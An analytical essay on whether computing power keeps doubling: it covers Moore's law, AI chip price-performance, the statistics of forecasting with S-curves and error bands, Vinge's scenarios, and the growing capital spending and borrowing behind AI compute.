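The cost of a transistor fell at least as fast as density rose during the industry's first decades. Moore reported in 1995 that a memory chip with more than four million transistors sold for less than a single planar transistor did in 1960. He estimated that the cost per transistor had fallen about ten-million-fold, even before adjusting for inflation, which means it halved about every 18 months for 35 years.

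The best measure of progress in AI chips is performance per dollar. The research institute Epoch AI estimated companies' quarterly purchases of 24 types of chip from 2023 to 2025, then divided the chips' combined performance by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Performance here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. Buyers who can use shorter numbers have therefore gained more than 49 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives a doubling time of 1.7 years.

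Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the doubling time is wide, from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Performance per dollar rose only about 2.5-fold over the whole period, so the trend is based on little more than one doubling. Progress was also uneven. Performance per dollar grew about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips from Nvidia, which received most of the spending. A longer comparison gives a similar rate, however. Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times higher, or one doubling every 1.7 years over nine years.

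Prices also change for reasons unrelated to engineering. The same Nvidia H100 chip gave 25 per cent more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, because its price had fallen from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation had made those dollars worth less. Profit margins account for some of the difference between makers, since Epoch AI counts Google's chips at what Google pays its suppliers and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. The performance figures come from specification sheets, and chips in use often perform well below them.

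Two other measures rise more slowly. The performance of machine learning hardware, regardless of price, has doubled every 2.3 years (Rahman, 2024, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*). The work that leading hardware does per unit of electricity has doubled every two years (Rahman, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). For computers in general, work per unit of electricity doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009.

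| Measure | Period | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Components on the most complex chips | 1959–1975 | 1 year |
| Transistors per dollar | 1960–1995 | 1.5 years |
| Speed of general-purpose processors | late 1980s and 1990s | 1.5 years |
| Speed of general-purpose processors | late 2010s | more than 20 years |
| Performance of AI chips | up to 2024 | 2.3 years |
| Work per unit of electricity, AI chips | up to about 2024 | 2 years |
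| Performance per dollar, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

Whether computing power is still doubling depends on the kind of computing. Recent hardware has sped up neural networks a great deal, but has done little for programs that must run one step after another. The hardware argument depends only on growth in the kind of computing that suits thinking machines. If those machines are neural networks, the figures for AI chips matter much more to the argument than the slowdown in ordinary processors.

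### Who paid for the next generation

Sales of each generation of chips funded the next. Better chips made new products possible, more people bought computers, and chipmakers put the proceeds into new factories. Moore credited much of the industry's progress to "a fantastically elastic market", in which people kept finding new uses for electronics as they got cheaper.

This loop works only if several things grow together. A faster chip is of little use if the computer's memory cannot supply data quickly enough or the customer's programs cannot keep the chip busy. The number of customers has to grow too, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, and a company that pays twice as much for a factory has to sell about twice as much to cover it. Each transistor still became cheaper to make, because transistor counts doubled faster than factory costs.

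In 1995, Moore described how expensive chip manufacturing had become. When he and his partners founded Intel in 1968, a typical piece of manufacturing equipment cost about $12,000. He expected one to cost $12 million within a couple of years. The new machines processed no more wafers (the discs of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips) an hour than the old ones, but each wafer had 16 times the area. At that price, equipment would cost about 60 times as much for the same area of silicon processed per hour. Factories under construction cost more than $2 billion, and he expected work on a $3 billion one to begin by 1998.

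Moore doubted that sales could keep up. The semiconductor industry had accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the world's economic output in 1986. If its growth continued, it would reach 1 per cent by about 2005, 10 per cent by about 2025, and all of it by the middle of the century. He therefore expected growth to slow fairly soon, and he came to believe that "financial realities" would control the pace of technical progress.

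A market can also fill up. Sales of a new product grow exponentially while most people do not own one, then level off, forming an S-curve. Chipmakers kept growing by finding new kinds of customer. Intel's sales of processors for personal computers peaked at about 350 million a year in 2011. Sales of that type of processor then fell by almost 10 per cent a year, while yearly sales of the simpler type used in phones and other small devices rose to about 20 billion. AI data centres have since become another large source of demand.

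Moravec's old-days equation matches the industry's output but leaves out its spending. If factories double in price every four years, some of the exponential growth in chip power comes from exponential growth in spending, and an industry with a fixed budget would probably have advanced more slowly. The historical curve is therefore weak evidence that steady effort produces steady doubling. A forecaster who extends it is also assuming that spending will keep growing.

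### The law as a shared target

A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, as well as new light-sensitive coatings and new ways of aligning the layers. Different companies make these. A supplier that finishes years early has no customers, and one that finishes late delays the rest. The doubling served as the common timetable they needed. To double the number of components in a given area, engineers have to shrink each dimension to about 0.7 of its former size, so every company could work out what the next generation required.

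The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, published these requirements as a technology road map. The version that Moore discussed in 1995 ran to 2010, and its next generation after 0.25 thousandths of a millimetre was 0.18. He told an audience of lithography engineers that ordinary optical methods would probably not work much beyond that point, and that they would "have to come up with something new" to keep the industry on its trend. He also said that he had trouble seeing more than a couple of generations ahead, and that engineers had been wrong before when they expected optical methods to fail.

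Intel's own history describes Moore's law as "the principle that would guide microchip development from that point forward". Because chipmakers used the prediction as a guide, it was partly self-fulfilling. Any company that fell behind risked losing customers to its competitors, so companies spent whatever was needed to keep up if they could afford it. This only partly explains why the curve was so smooth. Carmakers would also profit from doubling their cars' fuel economy every two years, but no target would make that possible. Chips could follow such a schedule because they consist of huge numbers of nearly identical parts that work better when they are smaller.

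### How the curve could fail without a physical barrier

The doubling depended on designers and customers as well as physics, so it could stop even if physics allowed it to continue. Vinge described two ways this might happen. In the first, from his 1993 paper, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because the design work was too complex to automate.

The performance of general-purpose processors began to level off in the early 2000s, roughly the date Vinge gave, but the cause was leakage and heat. Designers kept fitting more transistors on each chip after that, so the complexity of design work had not stopped them, and the slowdown does not confirm Vinge's explanation. His worry about design work remains reasonable, because if each generation takes more design effort than the last, chipmakers must either hire more engineers or automate more of the work.

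The second way begins with software. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which programmers never learn to make good use of more powerful machines. Ambitious projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers then see no reason to buy faster hardware, and manufacturers slow their plans to improve it, so Moore's law fails even though physics may still allow further progress. Later, research on new materials stagnates too, partly because scientists have no new generations of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stop improving. Vinge still regarded the Singularity as the most likely future, short of a catastrophe.

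In this scenario, the industry's economic loop runs in reverse. This happened to a mild degree when manufacturers turned to multiple cores, which many existing programs could not use. Demand for AI chips has instead grown, because neural networks can use nearly all the computing their developers can buy. Spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Chipmakers now depend heavily on AI developers. If those developers decided that more computing was no longer worth its cost, chipmakers would have the reason Vinge gave for slowing down, even if physics still allowed further progress.

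## Why a record of doubling is not a forecast

Anyone who projects the record of chip performance forward assumes that whatever produced it will continue. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) questioned whether we can trust exponential curves at all. He suspected that they were artifacts, arbitrary curves drawn through points that usually represent quite different things. He suggested that computing power per dollar fits an exponential so neatly because an exponential is the next simplest curve to try after a straight line.

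The choice between those two curves can greatly change a forecast. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) gives the example of devices that send signals from a person's brain to a computer, which carried 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that the devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. A straight line through the two points reaches 173 bits a minute in 2020, while an exponential reaches 1.4 million. Nordmann's own objection is that neither curve accounts for the great concentration a person needs to send each bit.

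Chip records contain many data points, but Broderick noticed that the points are not independent. Competition pushes every company to make its next processor a step better than its last, so each point starts from the one before. A few good years therefore raise all the later points, which makes a smooth curve weaker evidence about what comes next than it would be if the measurements were independent.

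Broderick did not dismiss the supposed rise towards a Singularity, scoring it 5 out of 10 for "bogosity", his measure of wishful thinking, on which the Flat Earth theory scores 10. He also thought records for the largest known prime number supported Moore's law, since they had gone from 909,525 digits in January 1998 to more than two million in June 1999. But those records came from a project that anyone with a computer could join, so they depended on the number of volunteers as well as on chip speed.

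### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

An S-curve starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is:

T = K/(1 + exp(−r(t − τ)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and τ is the date at which the quantity reaches half the ceiling. Long before τ, the 1 in the denominator makes almost no difference, so the formula is very nearly the exponential K × exp(r(t − τ)). The S-curve's percentage shortfall from that exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1 per cent too low at 1 per cent of the ceiling and 10 per cent too low at 10 per cent.

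The table follows three quantities that start at about 1 and at first double every two years.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 511,856 | 999 |

In year 10, a forecaster could detect the lower ceiling only by telling 31 from 32, and real measurements of technology are rarely that precise. The forecaster could not detect the higher ceiling at all.

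More careful curve fitting does not help much, because we can estimate the growth rate from early data but not the ceiling and the halfway date separately. If we double the ceiling and move the halfway date later by one doubling time, the early part of the curve stays almost the same. We can repeat this indefinitely, so the same early data are compatible with a ceiling just ahead and with one a million times higher. We may be able to locate a ceiling from other knowledge, such as the physics of leakage in small transistors.

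### One S-curve after another

In a 1995 talk, which Broderick describes, Vinge said that exponential growth within a single process is bound to level off and may even collapse, as animal populations do when they outgrow their food supply. But he described successful technologies as "usually a superposition of saturating curves of the individual technologies". When one method reaches its limit, another takes over, and the total keeps rising. In a September 2005 talk, he again pictured hardware progress as a line lying on top of the curves of separate technologies.

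Kurzweil made the same idea central to his law of accelerating returns. He counted five paradigms of computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. Because computing power per dollar had grown through all five, he expected a sixth, probably chips built in three dimensions, to take over when flat chips reached their limit.

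According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Kurzweil used Moore's law as a template for a single exponential that runs from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through life, brains and human technology, to a Singularity in the mid-2040s. After that, he expected intelligence to spread from Earth and saturate the universe. The evidence for this wider pattern is weaker than the evidence for growth in computing, because computing power per dollar can be measured in the same unit across decades, but no such unit covers both the origin of life and the invention of the transistor.

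Nordmann doubts that technology as a whole has accelerated, even in recent times. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. He was born in 1956 and thinks he has seen less change than she did. Comparing two lives proves little, since the result depends on which inventions one counts. The same problem affects any chart of milestones, including the ones Kurzweil used.

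### Modis and the lulls

Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has long worked with S-curves, accepts that they follow one another but denies that they add up to a runaway exponential. Modis (2011) argues in *there will be no singularity extended* that growth slows between one S-curve and the next, while things "regroup and reorganize themselves". He expected no runaway exponential trends before the middle of the century.

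Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, counted the transistors per square millimetre on the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel sold in each year from 1959 to 2013. They found six waves of growth. In each one, density rose at least tenfold in about six years, then hardly changed for at least three. A model with six S-curves fitted the data better than an exponential with one change of rate, even after a statistical penalty for its extra complexity.

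Modis seems to be right about the lulls, but they did not end the growth. A tenfold rise every nine years means doubling every 32 or 33 months, and Burg and Ausubel's simpler exponential model gives 33 months for the period after 1973. Over several decades, the waves and an exponential with that doubling time give about the same total growth. Some of the flat stretches may also reflect when one company chose to launch products. In addition, a model with six S-curves has 18 adjustable numbers to fit at most 55 yearly points.

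Modis also estimates, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, that only about a tenfold increase remains. The estimate depends on treating Kurzweil's "knee", where the exponential starts to climb steeply, as roughly the point where an S-curve begins to fall below the exponential. The arithmetic is sound, because an S-curve that is 10 per cent below the exponential has reached a tenth of its ceiling. But it applies only after the shortfall has appeared. An exponential has no knee of its own, as Kelly's redrawn graphs showed, so we cannot work out how far away the ceiling is from the place where a graph seems to turn upward.

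His other test uses 28 milestones in the history of the universe, which supporters of the Singularity had also used. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) says that an exponential trend would have produced five more milestones in the twenty years since his original study, and that nobody has observed any. Using an S-curve instead, he expects the next two around 2033 and 2078. The lack of new milestones counts against an exponential trend only if people can recognize a milestone soon after it happens. Someone who counted the spread of the internet or of conversational AI as a milestone would get a different total.

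### What the next technology would have to do

The argument from successive S-curves depends on a successor technology existing and on engineers finding it in time. Broderick thought someone was bound to take the next step in chipmaking, "assuming there is one and they can find it". The successor must also be cheap enough to win customers, or quickly become so, and have enough room for improvement to continue the trend for another decade or two.

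A late successor would delay growth. If computing power had been doubling every two years and then stood still for ten, it would end up at 1/32 of what the trend predicted, and every later date on the forecast would come ten years later. Without a successor, growth would end with the last S-curve.

Kurzweil's five paradigms of computing include four transitions from one technology to the next, all of which succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from its record alone, gives a probability of five in six that the next transition will succeed, but only one in two that the next five all will. These estimates are rough because they leave out what engineers know about the candidate technologies, but they show that four successes are weak evidence for a long run of further ones. The four are also a favourable sample, because people draw such charts for technologies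 that kept improving.

Nordmann made a related complaint in 2008. He wrote that chipmakers themselves wondered nervously whether nanotechnology could give Moore's law "another lease on life", while believers in the Singularity assumed it would.

### Moore's law against Wright's law

Researchers can test a forecasting rule by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then comparing it with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasting to compare six rules for predicting the unit costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer.

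Under a generalized Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft, cost falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. A common explanation for Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by making things.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. Nagy and colleagues confirmed the economist Devendra Sahal's earlier explanation that the two laws make the same predictions if cost falls exponentially and production rises exponentially over time. For example, if cost halves every four years and cumulative production doubles every two, cost falls by 29 per cent with each doubling of production. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the passage of time or the growth in production caused the fall.

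The difference matters for a forecast because under Moore's law chips keep improving however many are made, while under Wright's law they improve only as long as manufacturers keep making more of them, and progress slows if sales stop growing. The previous section's account of chipmaking, in which the income from each generation paid for the next, fits Wright's law better. But production of most of these technologies grew throughout the period, so the data contain few cases that could show which rule is right.

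A forecaster gains little by checking one rule against the other. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one rule overestimates progress, the other usually does too.

The comparison also showed that fitting past data well does not guarantee good forecasts. A rule by the economist William Nordhaus, which combined time and production, fit well but made large and erratic forecasting errors. Its extra adjustable numbers had let it fit chance variations in the past data as well as the trend. Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their final ranking.

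### An error band for twenty years

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how far wrong a forecast from Moore's law is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it falls by an average amount, plus or minus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. This expresses Broderick's point about independence mathematically: later years do not make up for a bad one, so errors accumulate.

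Their basic formula is:

A = τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the number of years ahead (not the halfway date of the S-curve, which uses the same symbol), and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from uncertainty about the trend, since a short record gives a poor estimate of the average yearly fall. The typical error in the logarithm of cost is K × √A, where K measures the size of the yearly shocks.

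With 20 years of data and a forecast 20 years ahead, A = 20 + 400/20 = 40. Half of this comes from future shocks and half from not knowing the trend. With only five years of data, A would be 100.

When Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would. Correcting for this raises the figure of 40 to about 73.

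For the transistor, Farmer and Lafond put the average yearly fall in the logarithm of cost at 0.50, which is a 39 per cent fall in cost, and K at 0.24. The calculation then runs as follows:

- The trend predicts a total fall of 20 × 0.50 = 10 in the logarithm, which makes a transistor about 22,000 times cheaper.
- The typical error is 0.24 × √73, or about 2.06.
- With 20 observations, a 95 per cent range extends 2.09 times the typical error to each side, which is about 4.3.
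- In ordinary numbers, an error of 4.3 in the logarithm is a factor of about 74.

The transistor would therefore probably end up between 300 times and 1.6 million times cheaper. An error of 4.3 equals between eight and nine years of average progress, so a price that the trend predicts in 20 years might plausibly arrive eight or nine years early or late. The transistor's price also fell unusually steadily for such a fast-improving technology. Computer memory improved almost as quickly, but its K is 0.38, and the same calculation gives an error of a factor of about 900 in each direction.

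Even these bands may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their original 66 technologies because they showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which technologies to leave out. Progress also tended to be somewhat slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, although Farmer and Lafond had less data for forecasts that long.

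The bands include the effect of past changes in trend because Farmer and Lafond left those changes in the data. They concluded that such changes occur but are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This finding is about the average technology, so a forecast based on a single curve can still be wrong.

### Exponentials that broke

Processor clock speed, for example, doubled every 2.2 years from 1981 to 2000. At that rate, processors would run at about 7 trillion steps a second in 2026, but heat and leakage have held them to a few billion. Nothing in the 19 years of steady growth indicated this limit, though an engineer who studied the voltages might have predicted it.

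The growth of transistor density slowed but did not stop. Burg and Ausubel find that density doubled every 17 months from 1959 and every 33 months from 1973. A forecaster in 1973 who assumed the earlier rate would continue for another 40 years would have predicted a density about 13,000 times too high for 2013. A 16-month change in the doubling time was enough to cause this error, even though nothing dramatic happened in 1973 and the industry kept making rapid progress for four more decades.

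Some exponential growth lasts only a short time. In his 1995 talk, Vinge said that the number of internet nodes was growing by 30 per cent a month, and that this could continue for a long time. At that rate, even one million nodes would have grown to more than 12 billion within three years, or about two for every person on Earth.

A trend can also reverse. The cost of building coal-fired power plants fell for much of the twentieth century, but Farmer and Lafond report that it began to rise in about 1980.

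### Doomsday on a Friday

The best-known formula that fitted the past but failed to predict the future was one for world population. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was mostly a joke, but the formula fitted the historical estimates very well.

According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they used 24 estimates of world population, from the year 0 to 1958. They fitted them to this equation, with N for population:

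dN/dt = a × N^(1 + k)

The best value of k was about 1, so yearly growth rose with the square of population. This is Moravec's equation with an exponent of 2. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) explains the reasoning in *1960*. More people make more discoveries, which allow the land to feed more people, and the larger population makes discoveries faster.

With k equal to 1, population doubles whenever the time left before the predicted date halves. The formula gives 2.7 billion people in 1960, 67 years before that date, then about 5.4 billion in 1993 and 10.8 billion in 2010. The real population in 2010 was about 7 billion. In early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, the formula gives about 1.8 trillion people, while the world has a little over 8 billion.

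The feedback failed because people in richer countries began to have fewer children than they could afford to raise. Alexander says that population left the hyperbolic path in 1961, the year after the article appeared. Willms points out that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, population was ahead of the formula. Both can be right, because the formula required growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 and 3 per cent by 1993. Actual growth reached about 2 per cent in the 1960s and then declined, so population ran ahead of the formula for a time and only later fell behind. Someone who checked only total population would have thought the formula was still working some thirty years after the acceleration ended.

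Alexander suggests that the world economy followed a similar path. By his account, its doubling time shrank for thousands of years, on a trend that would have reached infinite output in the early twenty-first century, but stopped shrinking in about 1960. He calls much of this very speculative, and the graphs rely on rough estimates of ancient output. But if he is right, anyone before 1960 who extended the trend would have predicted a singularity for about now, for reasons unrelated to computers. He adds that AI could restart the process if money could buy machine researchers.

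### Where the trend did better than the experts

Trends are still worth considering, because the alternative is often somebody's judgement, which can be worse. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. In AI, experts have tended to be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent results on AI tests suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

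Predictions of when growth will level off can also be wrong. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, publishes a widely used graph showing exponential growth in the systems' time horizons, meaning the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that the systems can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and put the curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. It therefore argued that a plateau soon was at least plausible.

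An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after that date, and METR's estimate for it was about three and a half hours, so the ceiling should have been around seven hours. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though it warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The estimates exceeded the fitted ceiling within months, as one might expect when early data cannot determine where a curve will level off.

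The explanation behind the S-curve might still be correct. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* proposes that gains from larger models and more data had levelled off, but that a second wave of gains had kept the total rising as models were trained to reason step by step. This is Vinge's picture of one curve taking over from another, and it doesn't establish whether a third wave will follow. The points on the graph are also uncertain, because each time horizon is an estimate from a statistical model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticizes the graph after fitting other statistical models to the same data.

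Farmer and Lafond's formula helps explain why a trend can forecast well a few years ahead but badly a few decades ahead. With 20 years of data, the basic value of A, which scales the expected squared error, is a little over 2 for a forecast two years ahead, 40 for 20 years and 120 for 40 years. They also warn that production departs from exponential growth more often than cost does. To illustrate that solar energy might grow faster than analysts expected, they extended its past growth and found that it could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. With a year to go, it supplies far less. Total computing power depends on both the cost of chips and how many people buy, so a forecast of it needs both kinds of trend.

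### Vinge's scenarios

Vinge's best-known prediction drew on the hardware trend, but he later advised against relying on any trend. At the USENIX conference in April 2005, he told his audience, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated". He also warned against accepting a single grand projection. He recommended working out several credible scenarios and watching for signs of which one was coming true. He admitted that scenarios would not cover every surprise, but hoped they would leave people better prepared than relying on a single projection would.

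He based three of his four scenarios on different things that can happen to exponential growth:

- *The Machines Stop*: growth ends in collapse. Almost everything depends on semiconductors, so an event that disabled them, such as an electromagnetic pulse, could take much of civilization down too.
- *Legacy Software Forever*: growth levels off, because engineers run out of ideas for hardware or cannot manage software beyond a certain complexity. Programmers spend their time digging through old code.
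- *The Technological Singularity*: growth continues for long enough to produce minds greater than human.

The fourth, *Ubiquitous Law Enforcement*, needs only a few more years of better hardware, together with software that lets a government watch everyone.

The levelling-off scenario resembles the "Age of Failed Dreams" that Vinge described two years later. One symptom he listed was programs growing larger while delivering less. He also proposed, half in jest, a "counterpoint to Moore's Law" named after Murphy, under which the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same amount to what software can do, so software would improve only linearly even if chips kept doubling at a steady pace forever.

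## How spending and electricity now drive the growth

The computing used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster than chips have improved, mostly because developers have spent more. Epoch AI estimates that training compute, the total number of operations used to train one model, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models. That means it doubles every 5.2 months, while the computing performance a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years.

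### Better chips and bigger budgets

Epoch AI puts yearly growth at a factor of 3.5 for the cost of training and 1.49 for chip performance per dollar. Since total computing power is spending multiplied by price-performance, these give growth of 5.2 times a year, close to the measured 5. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which lets us work out how much each factor contributes:

ln 3.5 + ln 1.49 = 1.25 + 0.40 = 1.65

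Spending contributes 1.25 of the 1.65, or 76 per cent, and better chips contribute 24 per cent.

The same method works for the world's supply of AI chips. The combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Dividing that by 1.49 leaves a factor of 1.68 for spending.

| What is growing | Yearly factor | Share from spending | Share from better chips |
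|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train the largest language models | 5 | 76% | 24% |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5 | 56% | 44% |

These shares are rough, because the rates cover different periods and Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range of 4 to 6 times a year for the growth in training compute alone. But the effect of spending is much larger than these errors. Over five years, growth by a factor of 5 a year multiplies training compute by about 3,100, while the same improvement in chips on a fixed budget would multiply it by about 7.

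The growth in supply has already slowed once. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the computing power of new chips grew about sixfold, doubling about every five months. The doubling time has since risen to about nine months, whereas hyperbolic growth would require it to keep shrinking. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

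### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

Part of the extra money has paid for longer training. Epoch AI divided the growth in training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69 times) and longer training (1.53 times). Measured logarithmically, faster chips contributed about a quarter of the growth, more chips two fifths, and longer training a third.

Longer training has a limit, because chips and methods improve while a run is under way and a developer who waits can start with better ones. Suppose a model must be ready by date T and its training starts at date s. If chips and methods together improve at a rate g, and the run keeps the ones it started with, its result is proportional to:

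exp(gs) × (T − s)

If a training run must end by a fixed date, starting later allows it to use better methods and hardware but leaves less time for training. The run achieves the most when it lasts 1/g years, where g is the combined growth rate of methods and hardware. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and at that rate they would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent range from August 2025 to September 2029.

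After that, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster. They might also add new chips during a run, which would weaken the reason for stopping.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only while the largest developers take a growing share of that supply. So far they have had plenty of room to increase their share. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Together, the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 could have done this in under a day, even at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

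Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half in total. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers and to other uses, such as choosing what people see on social media.

OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the total and kept growing this much faster than it, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. They could then grow only as fast as the total. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if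 AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### How long the money can grow

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta account for much of this spending. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that their plans for the year included about $725 billion of capital spending (money spent on things that last, such as servers and buildings), 77 per cent more than in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their plans at $720–740 billion after the firms announced their third-quarter results. Not all of this money goes to AI computing. In that quarter, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital spending.

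The table starts from $730 billion and applies the 77 per cent growth rate. The projection is based on world output of $120 trillion in 2026, rising by 5 per cent a year including inflation. The last column gives analysts' forecasts from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which cover a group of large data-centre owners whose total for 2026 is slightly higher.

| Year | Spending at 77% growth | Share of world output | Analysts' forecast |
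|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 0.6% | $0.78 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.0% | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 2.9% | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.2 trillion | 4.9% | $1.2 trillion |

At this rate, four companies' capital spending would pass a tenth of world output in 2032 and equal all of it in 2036. If spending grew by 70 per cent a year instead, it would equal world output only a year later, in 2037. Moore used the same kind of calculation in 1995 to argue that chip sales would have to slow down.

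The analysts expect the slowdown almost immediately. If spending levels off after 2027, the computing power of new chips will grow only as fast as chips improve, about 50% a year. But analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low. According to The Next Web (2026), their average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Their forecasts for 2028 and later may mainly reflect a reluctance to predict another doubling.

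Together, the companies no longer bring in enough cash to pay for the growth. Epoch AI found that capital spending by the same four firms and Oracle was growing by about 70 per cent a year, while the cash from their operations grew by 23 per cent. It calculated that spending would overtake this cash around the third quarter of 2026, and it has. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that the five spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operations. The companies are still profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over its working life, but most now need savings, loans or new shares to keep building.

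### Borrowing against future revenue

Lenders have so far been willing to finance this growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion in loans for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75 per cent interest. The remaining $4.5 billion, which has no such guarantee, pays 8.5 per cent.

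Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centres for Anthropic, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Anthropic's revenue has since passed a rate of $47 billion a year, as of May 2026, which supports the lenders' judgement.

However, the guarantees would be worth least in a general slump. Broadcom and Google profit from the same boom as Anthropic. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might miss its payments just as the guarantors' own sales fell and the chips backing the loans lost value.

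In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach compares the build-out to a leveraged buyout, in which a buyer borrows heavily to acquire a business and repays the loans from its earnings. The deal fails if the earnings come too late or are too small. Dubach asks what would happen if the cost of running AI models fell a hundredfold before the owners had written off their equipment. Such a drop would help the hardware argument, but it could ruin the people who paid for the older equipment.

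Some investors have begun to worry. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion of its market value in a day after its third-quarter results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Slower growth in its search business was part of the reason. In a Bank of America survey that PYMNTS cites, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the large data-centre owners to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Customers were more confident. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budget.

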